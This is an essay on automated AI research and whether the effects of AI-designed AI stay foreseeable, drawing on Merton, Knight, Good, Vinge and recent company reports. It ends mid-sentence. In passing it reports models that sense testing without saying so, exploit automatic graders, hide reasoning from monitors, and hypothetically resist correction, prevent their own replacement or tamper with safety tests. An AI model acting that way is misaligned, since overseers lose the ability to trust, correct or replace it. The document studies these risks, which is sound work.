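# AI systems that design other AI systems: whether their consequences are harder to foresee, and what awareness of those consequences would require

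## AI that designs AI, and what makes an effect foreseeable

AI research automation is the use of AI to build and improve AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Developers give much of that work to agents, AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. Citing a stock-market filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

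In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a person would set off an "intelligence explosion", a passage that Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) quote at the start of *When AI Builds AI*, their account of an expert workshop. The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. (A successor is any system that an earlier AI system designed or trained, wholly or partly.) Companies define the term differently, as the *Los Angeles Times* noted in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* applies it to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, and by that definition it is already under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs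 and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that no one has achieved this yet. The narrower definition is more useful. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Whether this work makes the effects of AI harder to foresee depends on what AI systems do when they help design other systems, and just as much on what "foresee" means. People use the word loosely.

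### The steps of building a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to produce new text from the text it is given. Engineers set these numbers indirectly, by writing a training procedure that runs the model through a vast quantity of examples and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to a target. Developers choose the data and the procedure, but they learn what the finished model does mostly by testing it.

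The work begins with an idea, such as a change in the data that might make the model better at arithmetic. Someone writes the code and then collects or generates the data. A full training run is expensive, so the team first tests the idea on small models. Ideas that work there go into a large run, which staff monitor for crashes and signs that the training is going wrong. They then test the trained model for abilities and hazards, and use the results to come up with the next idea.

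AI can enter at any of these points. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading company said that internal AI tools had produced training data in the form of about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have made. To test models, developers use language models at massive scale to grade the answers of other language models, a job that once took human judgement.

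The help varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves finished models to users. Help with code still matters a lot. All the researchers who described their working days for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* stressed engineering and debugging and how much time these can take, while having ideas seemed quick by comparison.

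### Three ways AI takes part

The oldest form is automated search, in which a program generates candidate designs, tests and scores each one, and uses the scores to choose the next batch. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one neural network propose layouts for others. It went through 12,800 layouts on an image-recognition test before the researchers took the best. People decide in advance what may vary and what counts as good, so the winning layout may look odd, but it stays within the limits they set and they know what it was selected for. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey in the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, excludes this kind of search from recursive self-improvement because it improves a separate algorithm and leaves the searching system unchanged.

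Agents that do research tasks have more freedom, because they choose what to vary and write the code to try it. Anthropic built a team of Claude agents to work on a well-specified problem in AI safety. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results in its own isolated computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. Another system, A-Evolve-Training, was assigned to improve a 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds of experiments, it tried different training techniques and used what it learned to adjust later ones, with modest gains, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026).

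In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested how inventive such agents are. They asked agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human technique has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of its gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result covers one technique and an early version of the test, so it doesn't support a general conclusion about machine creativity, but it suggests that carrying out research and originating it are separate skills.

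The third way is for a system to rewrite its own code. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* describes the theoretical model, the Gödel machine, which would change its own program only after formally proving that the change was beneficial. In 2025, Jeff Clune, a researcher at the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind, and a team at the Tokyo company Sakana AI built a practical variant, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Today Headline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here* describes an agent that takes a coding test, reads the logs of its performance, and proposes one change to its code that would probably raise the score. It then makes the change and retakes the test. Every version that still works goes into an archive, even if it scores below its parent. The next round can start from any archived version, so the process can return to an earlier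 one when a line of changes stops helping. After 80 generations, the score on SWE-Bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a test score instead of a proof. A proof would establish what the theorem states before the change is made, whereas the score comes after the change and reflects only what the test happens to measure.

Most self-rewriting systems so far change only the software around a model, such as its instructions, tools and memory, and not its weights. According to a survey by 虎嗅网, one such system, ELITE, raised a score on a harder coding test from 60.0% to 85.6%. The survey also describes an experimental method, Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen before. Smaller models either gained nothing from the method or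 were damaged by it. The survey counts a change as self-improvement only if the next version inherits it. A model that answers a question better by spending longer on it does not qualify, because the model itself is unchanged.

### A scale of automation

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI proposed a way to measure how much of this work AI does. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, from monitoring a training run to deciding whether to scale up a technique, and rates each from 0 to 5. O\*NET, the database of occupations and tasks that economists use for the American economy, described computer research too vaguely for this purpose. Anthropic has since adopted the scale, and the levels now often carry the prefix AL.

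| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | All of the task |
| AL1, marginal | Look-ups, brainstorming, polishing of text | The task, much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
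| AL5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Mint reported that in August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development was at AL4, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. However, Claude itself did the grading, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and they do not carry over to other scales. The Chinese researchers whose work prompted the first of the Live Science articles, for example, use five levels of their own, the highest of which are for systems that improve their way of improving. Epoch AI adds a more serious caveat in a footnote, which is that future AI systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, and a list of tasks drawn from human work would then miss that progress. The theory of foresight also deals extensively with incomplete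 lists.

### Unintended and unanticipated

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in 1936. Later writers often treat "unintended" as a synonym for "unanticipated", but a person can expect an effect without aiming at it. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy expects the patient's hair to fall out but does not aim at it, so the hair loss is unintended but fully anticipated. Merton also noted that an effect nobody wanted or expected may turn out to be welcome.

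*The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the reasons Merton gave for why people fail to anticipate consequences: ignorance, complexity, error, the "imperious immediacy" of interests, basic values, and predictions that become public. Merton began with ignorance, and called "the existing state of knowledge" the most obvious limit (quoted in Chopra, *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*). Some of the missing knowledge does not exist yet, and some exists or could exist but would take more time and effort than people will give it. Complexity means that so many causes interact that small differences at the start lead to quite different results. For Merton, the typical error was to assume, out of habit, that what worked before will work again. A team that has scaled up five training recipes without trouble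 may check the sixth less carefully.

Interests and values can keep people from considering consequences even when the knowledge is available. A person can want the intended result so badly that they ignore the others, or can believe that duty requires the act whatever follows from it. More research doesn't solve either problem. The last source is a public prediction that helps prevent what it predicts. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer. The forecast helped spur workers to organise, which slowed the development Marx had predicted.

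A company that builds AI with AI may be able to reduce the first three sources with better tests or more capable assistants, because they are problems of knowledge. A race with competitors is a problem of interests, so a longer list of side effects from an assistant has little effect once a manager has decided to ship.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

People can be ignorant of an outcome to different degrees. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people know the odds, either from the symmetry of a die or from long records like an insurer's. Large training runs generate such records. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or roughly one every three hours, and an engineer planning a similar run can allow for interruptions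 at that rate.

Under what Knight calls "uncertainty", people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. The intelligence explosion, which has been recognized as a possibility since 1964, belongs in this category. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe broadly agreed that such a scenario was possible, but they differed widely on how likely it was. New data might not settle the disagreement, because each camp brings its own assumptions about how AI research works.

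Unawareness, which means not having considered a possible outcome at all, is worse than either. Standard decision theory does not account for it. The theory calculates the expected value of an action by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the products, with the probabilities summing to one. An outcome that never came to mind gets no probability, not even zero. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson ask how a reasonable person should cope with this, and in particular how that person's beliefs should change when they become aware of new possible outcomes.

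Awareness can grow in two ways. In a refinement, a possibility already on the list splits into finer ones: "the model will give bad medical advice" becomes "it will do so only in long conversations" and "it will do so from the start". In an expansion, something new joins the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a tidy rule for such cases, known as reverse Bayesianism, which says that the old possibilities should keep their relative odds:

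P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose a training run fails, and an engineer gives a 0.6 probability that bad data caused it and 0.4 that a faulty chip did. A colleague then suggests that another team's agent changed a settings file overnight, a possibility the engineer had not considered. If the new explanation gets 0.2, the rule leaves 0.48 for the data and 0.32 for the chip, so the ratio between them is still three to two.

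Steele and Stefánsson think the rule fails in general, and they give a counterexample. Someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and suspects an affair rather than an ordinary friendship. Then another friend mentions the possibility of a surprise birthday party. A party would explain the visit, and considering it makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two original hypotheses changes. The objection seems right. It means that a developer cannot simply reserve 10% for "something we have not thought of" and trust the other estimates, because discovering that thing may change them too. A person can still expect their awareness to grow because they have been surprised before, and Steele and Stefánsson discuss how to reason from that expectation.

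### Kind and instance, by whom and when

Meta's engineers could foresee that chips would fail, but not which chip would fail or when. Foreseeing the kind of event was enough for most purposes, since they could prepare by saving their progress often. When people disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour was predictable, one side is often talking about the kind of behaviour and the other about a specific instance of it.

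To claim foresight fairly, someone must predict a kind of effect narrow enough that people could test for it, guard against it, or cancel the project because of it. "Something will go wrong" is too broad, even though anyone who predicts it will be right. Courts draw a similar line in negligence cases when they ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm. An effect is foreseeable if a competent person could have named its kind in advance with the knowledge then available. It is unforeseen if nobody responsible did so, whether or not they could have. Many effects are both foreseeable and unforeseen, and those are the ones people are blamed for.

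"With the knowledge then available" means that whether an effect counts as foreseeable depends on the date. When manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons in the early 1930s, no chemist could have named damage to the ozone layer as a likely effect. In 1974, when refrigerators still used the same chemicals, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this damage, about a decade before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

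It also matters who is trying to foresee an effect. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise", in which AI research speeds up enormously inside companies, out of sight, until the resulting systems begin to act in the world. That would surprise a government, but not necessarily the staff who watched it happen. An AI agent might also foresee the effects of its own work. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, but that their results could become hard for people to understand, for instance by resting on novel mathematics. If an agent notes a side effect deep in a log that no one opens, the knowledge is available but no one can act on it, so by the definitions above the effect is foreseeable but still unforeseen.

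### An example: the cheaper training recipe

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut the cost of one stage of training. The agent tries forty variants on a small model and recommends one that drops every training example already easy for the small model and replaces human graders with an AI grader. The agent estimates that this would save 30%. An engineer reads a one-page summary and approves the change, which puts the work at AL4. Five things might follow.

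| Possible effect | Intended? | State of knowledge before the run | Who could have named it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs about 30% less | Yes | Risk, if past small trials give a record of how savings carry over | The agent and the engineer, before the run |
| The successor gets worse at Welsh | No | Uncertainty, until someone counts the dropped examples by language | Anyone who made the count, before the run |
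| The successor flatters its users, because the AI grader rewards flattery | No | Uncertainty: a familiar kind, in a form hard to guess | A specialist, before the run; an ordinary tester, after it |
| The company spends the saving on extra runs and uses more computing power in total | Not by the engineer | Uncertainty | An economist, or the finance department, at any time |
| An effect of a kind that nobody has thought of | No | Unawareness | Nobody, until the list grows |

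The Welsh case is an example of Merton's ignorance, of a kind that is easy to remedy. An hour's work would have turned an open question into a near certainty. If the engineer had done the count and gone ahead anyway, the loss would have been anticipated but still unintended. The extra computing is closer to Merton's immediacy of interests. Economists have known since William Stanley Jevons wrote about coal in 1865 that greater efficiency can raise total use, but the agent's task was to make one stage more efficient, and nobody had a reason to look beyond that.

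Flattery is the entry people are most likely to argue about. A specialist would correctly say that a model trained against an automatic grader tends to learn whatever the grader rewards, and that the team should have expected something like this. The engineer would correctly reply that the model might have learned to write longer answers, sound confident or overuse bullet points instead, and that no test for flattery was scheduled. The prediction that a model will exploit its grader may be specific enough to justify adding a second, independent grader, but it is too broad for anyone to know from it which test to write.

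The last row has no example because any effect we could name would no longer belong there. We can only give past examples, such as damage to the ozone layer, which belonged there in 1930.

A human engineer might have proposed the same recipe, with the same five results. Using an agent changes the right-hand column more than the left. An engineer who dropped the easy examples would have known why, and a colleague could have asked. With the agent, the reason is in the records of forty trials, which the person who approved the recipe did not read. If somebody thought to ask, another AI system could search those records for the word "Welsh" in a second.

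## The view that change will outrun foresight

The engineer who approved the cheaper training recipe could have read the records of all forty trials in a few days. People who think change will outrun foresight expect this kind of review to become impossible. They argue that AI systems will soon do so much research, so fast, that people will learn what a successor does only after it has done it, when another has already taken its place. The idea is much older than the technology. Its first well-known statement drew a reply within months, and people still give the same reply today.

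### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he set out to refute a popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and so must always stay under their control.

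His evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored positions by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It periodically reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built "sooner or later", but he worried that understanding might come only after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because signals about the body's position do not reach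 the brain. Similarly, an off switch is little help to an operator who does not know when to use it. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from such machines. "A machine is not a genie", he replied in *Science* that September, and apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in a later comment on an older paper of Wiener's he still judged the fears "largely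 unjustified" (Samuel, 1981).

Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, but that does not settle whether anyone can foresee it. A person can write every rule and still not know what follows from them, as happened when Samuel's own program beat him. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an example from geometry. A program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle and its mirror image as two congruent triangles, and Good thought this better than the proof its programmers would have found. Samuel's reply works better as a point about responsibility that Wiener could have accepted, namely that people should not blame the machine for a purpose they chose badly.

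### Machines that design machines

Wiener and Samuel were arguing about machines that people design, while Good wrote about what happens when machines take over the designing. Alan Turing had expressed a similar idea in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). In the 1962 essay, Good proposed to educate a machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

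The better-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and believed that his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. Machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On this account, prediction fails at the second generation because the design principles are unfamiliar, and it would fail even if that generation took fifty years to arrive.

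In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) extended the claim from machines to history in general. He argued that soon after people create an intelligence greater than their own, events reach a point "where our models must be discarded". He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He added that even the researchers responsible might be surprised, and imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

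Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. He found the strong sort hard to describe, so he illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought that most speculation relied on the weak sort, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong sort.

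His case that we cannot predict events beyond the singularity rests on analogies, as he admitted, and he still made predictions past that point. He expected competition to defeat any ban on the technology, and designs bound by strict rules to lose out to freer ones. He also expected demand for human-level minds in minor jobs. If every model fails at the singularity, those forecasts fail too. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that models fail when they depend on people being the most intelligent agents, which includes most models in economics and politics but not those in physics.

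### The argument today

The view now has adherents among the people building the systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Stated as premises, their case and similar ones come to this:

1. Speed: AI agents do research faster than people can judge the results, and each improvement shortens the wait for the next.
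2. Volume: the agents produce far more than people can read, so people come to depend on summaries and on AI reviewers.
3. Distance: with each generation AI systems contribute more of the design, and people understand less of how it works or why it took that form.
4. Compounding: a flaw in one generation can pass into the next and grow, because the flawed system helps to build its successor.

Proponents of this view conclude from these premises that people will not foresee the important effects of later systems in time to do anything about them.

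The evidence on speed is mixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI assists research, that better AI strengthens the assistance, and that the process can sustain itself without people. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but it does not establish the other two. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Models in which research accelerates itself, such as the simple exponential one that Lermen uses, assume that the agents overcome bottlenecks like slow experiments and scarce chips. In a joint statement of July 2026, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced, staff of the major Western AI companies wrote more cautiously that it was "hard to predict exactly how much" automation would accelerate progress.

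### A trillion tokens a day

The claim about volume does not depend on any acceleration. Simon Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, worked it out from the number of agents that companies have talked of running. Models write in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than an English word. Lermen assumed 10,000 agents at 1,000 tokens a second each, and compared them with 1,000 people who do nothing for forty hours a week but read, at 250 words a minute:

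10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.9 trillion tokens a day

1,000 readers × 250 words × 2,400 minutes a week ÷ 7 ≈ 86 million words a day

The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the readers can read. Lermen expects the ratio to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if the number of agents keeps pace, the ratio passes a million to one after four years. The forecast leaves out improvements in software, which would let the same chips run more agents.

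These assumptions are generous, because a thousand tokens a second is fast and agents spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But at a hundred tokens a second for half of each day, the agents would still write 500 times as much as the readers could read, so the conclusion holds even if the original estimates are much too high.

Whether it matters that most logs go unread depends on what the readers are looking for. No director of a large laboratory reads every notebook, and much of what agents write is the equivalent of passing thoughts. Suppose each agent's log runs to 10,000 words, so that the thousand readers get through roughly 10,000 of the 100 million logs produced each day. If one log in a thousand contains a certain kind of fault, they will see about ten examples a day. If only a single log contains it, their chance of seeing it that day is one in 10,000. The volume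 of logs therefore makes it hard to find a rare event, such as one agent's decision to tamper with a safety test, but is a much smaller obstacle to noticing a habit. These figures hold only if readers recognise the fault when they see it. Lermen doubts that they will stay alert, because people who supervise a competent automatic process tend to stop checking once the first few rounds come out right.

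Other AI systems could read the logs and report to people. To keep people informed about everything, the reports would have to compress the record about 10,000 to one, so a 300-word page would stand for three million words. An AI system would decide what to leave out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that such review is useful but cannot replace human understanding until somebody proves it adequate. Lermen argues that a trustworthy AI overseer is itself something safety research has yet to produce.

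AI review does catch problems that people miss, however. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old changes to its code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had already caused visible trouble, so the result is better evidence about familiar kinds of fault than about new ones.

### Grown more than designed

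OpenAI is trying to automate its own research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI "is grown more than designed". In his account, simple training steps, repeated with an enormous amount of computing power, produce a system so complex that studying it resembles neuroscience. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it but cannot fully describe what the whole does. Large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and their results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

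Pachocki is most troubled by generalisation, which is how a system applies what it learned in training to new situations. A developer can reward honest behaviour in a million training examples without knowing what the model will do in circumstances unlike any of those examples. Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory of generalisation and thinks one is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He argues that, for now, being able to check whether a safety technique has worked may matter even more than the technique itself.

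OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. The company tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that training gives the models no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating how they reason, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

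Pachocki's evidence also holds for systems that people trained, so it shows that developers understand their products poorly, but not that automation is the cause. Automation could still make matters worse in at least two ways. First, Lermen points to experimental methods that let a model reason in strings of numbers instead of words. An agent instructed to improve efficiency might well adopt one of them, and people would then be unable to read the model's chain of thought. Second, Chan and colleagues warn that companies may employ fewer researchers, and that those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of their own systems that they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These changes would widen the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight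 it gets, by increasing the need and reducing the oversight available.

Pachocki calls for "extreme caution" and says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants governments to coordinate internationally. He also says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. This is what Merton called the immediacy of interests, since Pachocki is making a choice whose danger he has already described.

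### Three futures and one inherited flaw

Anthropic set out its own expectations in June 2026, in the essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for its Anthropic Institute. It describes three futures:

- Progress stalls, perhaps because research judgement does not improve with more computing power or because chips and electricity run short. Existing models still spread through the economy and change it a good deal. The essay includes this future for completeness and thinks it unlikely.
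- AI does most of the development work while people continue to choose directions and judge results. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more, and the slowest human steps would limit the pace. The essay considers this the likely course, and mentions that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.
- AI systems design their own successors, at a pace that depends on computing power and on more efficient algorithms. People turn mostly to oversight and verification.

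Anthropic's admissions of ignorance are mostly about full self-improvement, the scenario in which it is least certain how alignment would turn out. It has no good intuitions about an economy in which human labour is no longer competitive. It says it "can't predict" what full automation would mean for most people's daily lives, or what will happen when fast-moving AI meets slow-moving institutions. It does predict some of the slowness. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election that a constitution has fixed. Like Vinge, Anthropic keeps forecasting past the point where it says forecasts fail, and it is most confident about limits that lie outside the AI.

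The essay also makes the clearest claim about compounding. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. If such models build their successors, the essay suggests, misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It could equally shrink, if the models are good enough at safety research to correct it, or wise enough to stop.

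A little arithmetic shows why it is hard to tell which of these is happening. Let *f* be the share of tasks in which the first model misbehaves in some particular way, and suppose each successor does so *r* times as often as the model before it. After *n* generations the share is:

*f* × *r*ⁿ

Suppose a flaw appears in one task in 100,000, and its frequency is multiplied by *r* with each generation. After ten generations, it has almost vanished if *r* is one half, but appears in 59% of tasks if *r* is 3. If the developer's tests detect nothing rarer than one case in a thousand, then with *r* at 3 the first four successors pass, just as they would if the flaw were dying out, and the fifth fails. Nobody has measured *r* for any flaw that matters, and it need not stay constant, since developers who find a fault will try to train it out. The essay acknowledges that people may be unable to build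 and verify the tools they would need to tell whether a flaw is spreading or dying out.

### Work that comes with a score

Better safety research could supply those tools, and the same agents that improve AI could do the research. Lermen argues that automation will still favour capability research, because its progress can be scored. A program either passes its tests or fails, so an agent can try thousands of variations and keep whatever raises the score. The best models' scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a comparable measure of honesty or willingness to accept correction. Experiments can't settle some safety questions, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it want different things.

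Existing tests can mislead, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Lermen argues that a model might fake good intentions in this way, though it cannot fake a high score in mathematics. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview. In 29% of transcripts, probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it knew it was being tested, but it mentioned the suspicion in only about 1%. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

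That contrast is slightly overstated, because a rising score can mislead in capability research too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models which grade their own work learn to exploit the grader. It also finds, in support of the contrast, that models which train on their own output improve where someone can check the answers and deteriorate where no one can.

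A more awkward case for Lermen is an alignment research problem that suited automation very well. Anthropic asked its team of Claude agents whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

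The task suited automation because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules beforehand, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Automation therefore suits work that can be scored reliably, which includes some safety research. There is no such score for predicting what a successor will do in untested circumstances, which is the question that matters for foresight. If Lermen is broadly right, automation will produce new systems faster than it produces knowledge of how they behave.

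### What speed does and does not do

Of the four premises, speed gets the most attention, but on its own it only shortens the time people have to react. Anyone could have foreseen overproduction in Wiener's bottle factory, and the owner could have avoided ruin by setting a limit on stock before switching on the machines. Stock exchanges similarly program trading to halt after a steep fall. A precaution set in advance works at the machine's speed, provided that somebody has foreseen the kind of trouble it is meant to prevent. Vinge's weak superhumanity, a fast mind of a familiar sort, might escape its keepers, but they would know what kind of trouble to expect.

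Volume makes existing knowledge about effects hard to find, as with the missing Welsh examples in the agent's records, but it does not make the effects unknowable either. Better searches and samples can recover some of that knowledge.

The strong conclusion, that even the kinds of effects are unforeseeable, depends on distance and compounding, for which the evidence is thinner. Distance is partly an observed fact, but so far mainly about how people train neural networks, and compounding across generations is still a conjecture. People who hold this view are also quite specific about what might go wrong. Lermen describes a system that misrepresents its intentions, resists correction and prevents its own replacement, so that developers can no longer retrain it, pause it or go back to an earlier model. An outcome that someone can describe in such detail is a case of Knight's uncertainty, not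 unawareness. Only Good's unguessable principles and Vinge's wall imply effects of kinds that nobody has thought of.

Speed matters much more when each generation of models also differs greatly from the last. Suppose researchers need six months to understand a new model properly, and a successor arrives every month. Their understanding is always six generations old. This delay matters little if the newest model works on much the same principles as the one they studied, because they can still apply what they learned. But if each generation departs from the last in ways that people did not choose, their account will be accurate only for a model that is no longer in use.

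## The view that effects will stay foreseeable

People who expect the effects of AI-designed AI to stay foreseeable mostly accept that research will speed up and that nobody will read all the logs. They dispute how much harder this will make the effects to foresee. A developer that understands its models six months late may still have time to act, as long as the newest model has done little outside the company.

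### Waiting for adoption

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and the spread of those products through society. They argue that benefits and harms arise mainly when people use AI, and that use spreads over decades. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. They took about forty years to learn to power each machine separately and to lay out the whole building around a production line.

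Their figures for AI show a similar pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan told O'Reilly in 2025 that, about a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day.

In the same conversation, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to these patterns. He and Kapoor later wrote, in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. In his July 2026 keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made this condition part of his main claim, saying that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future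 effects unlike past ones.

Narayanan was still not worried about AI self-improvement. A company that announces it might mean only that a model suggested many small adjustments and software kept those that worked, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". It might also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expected the first kind sooner because speed and efficiency, unlike creativity, are easy to measure. Even the second kind would not by itself cure a disease, since a clinical trial can need thousands of patients and more than ten years.

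Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what AI's effects will be. They call its social impact three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if models stop improving. They note that AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen. Slow adoption therefore offers a chance to notice an effect while it is small, which is a weaker claim than that the effect can be foreseen, and easier to defend. For example, the hospital software company Epic tested its tool for predicting sepsis and found it accurate, but in use the tool missed two thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The testers missed this mistake, which was discovered when hospitals used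 the tool.

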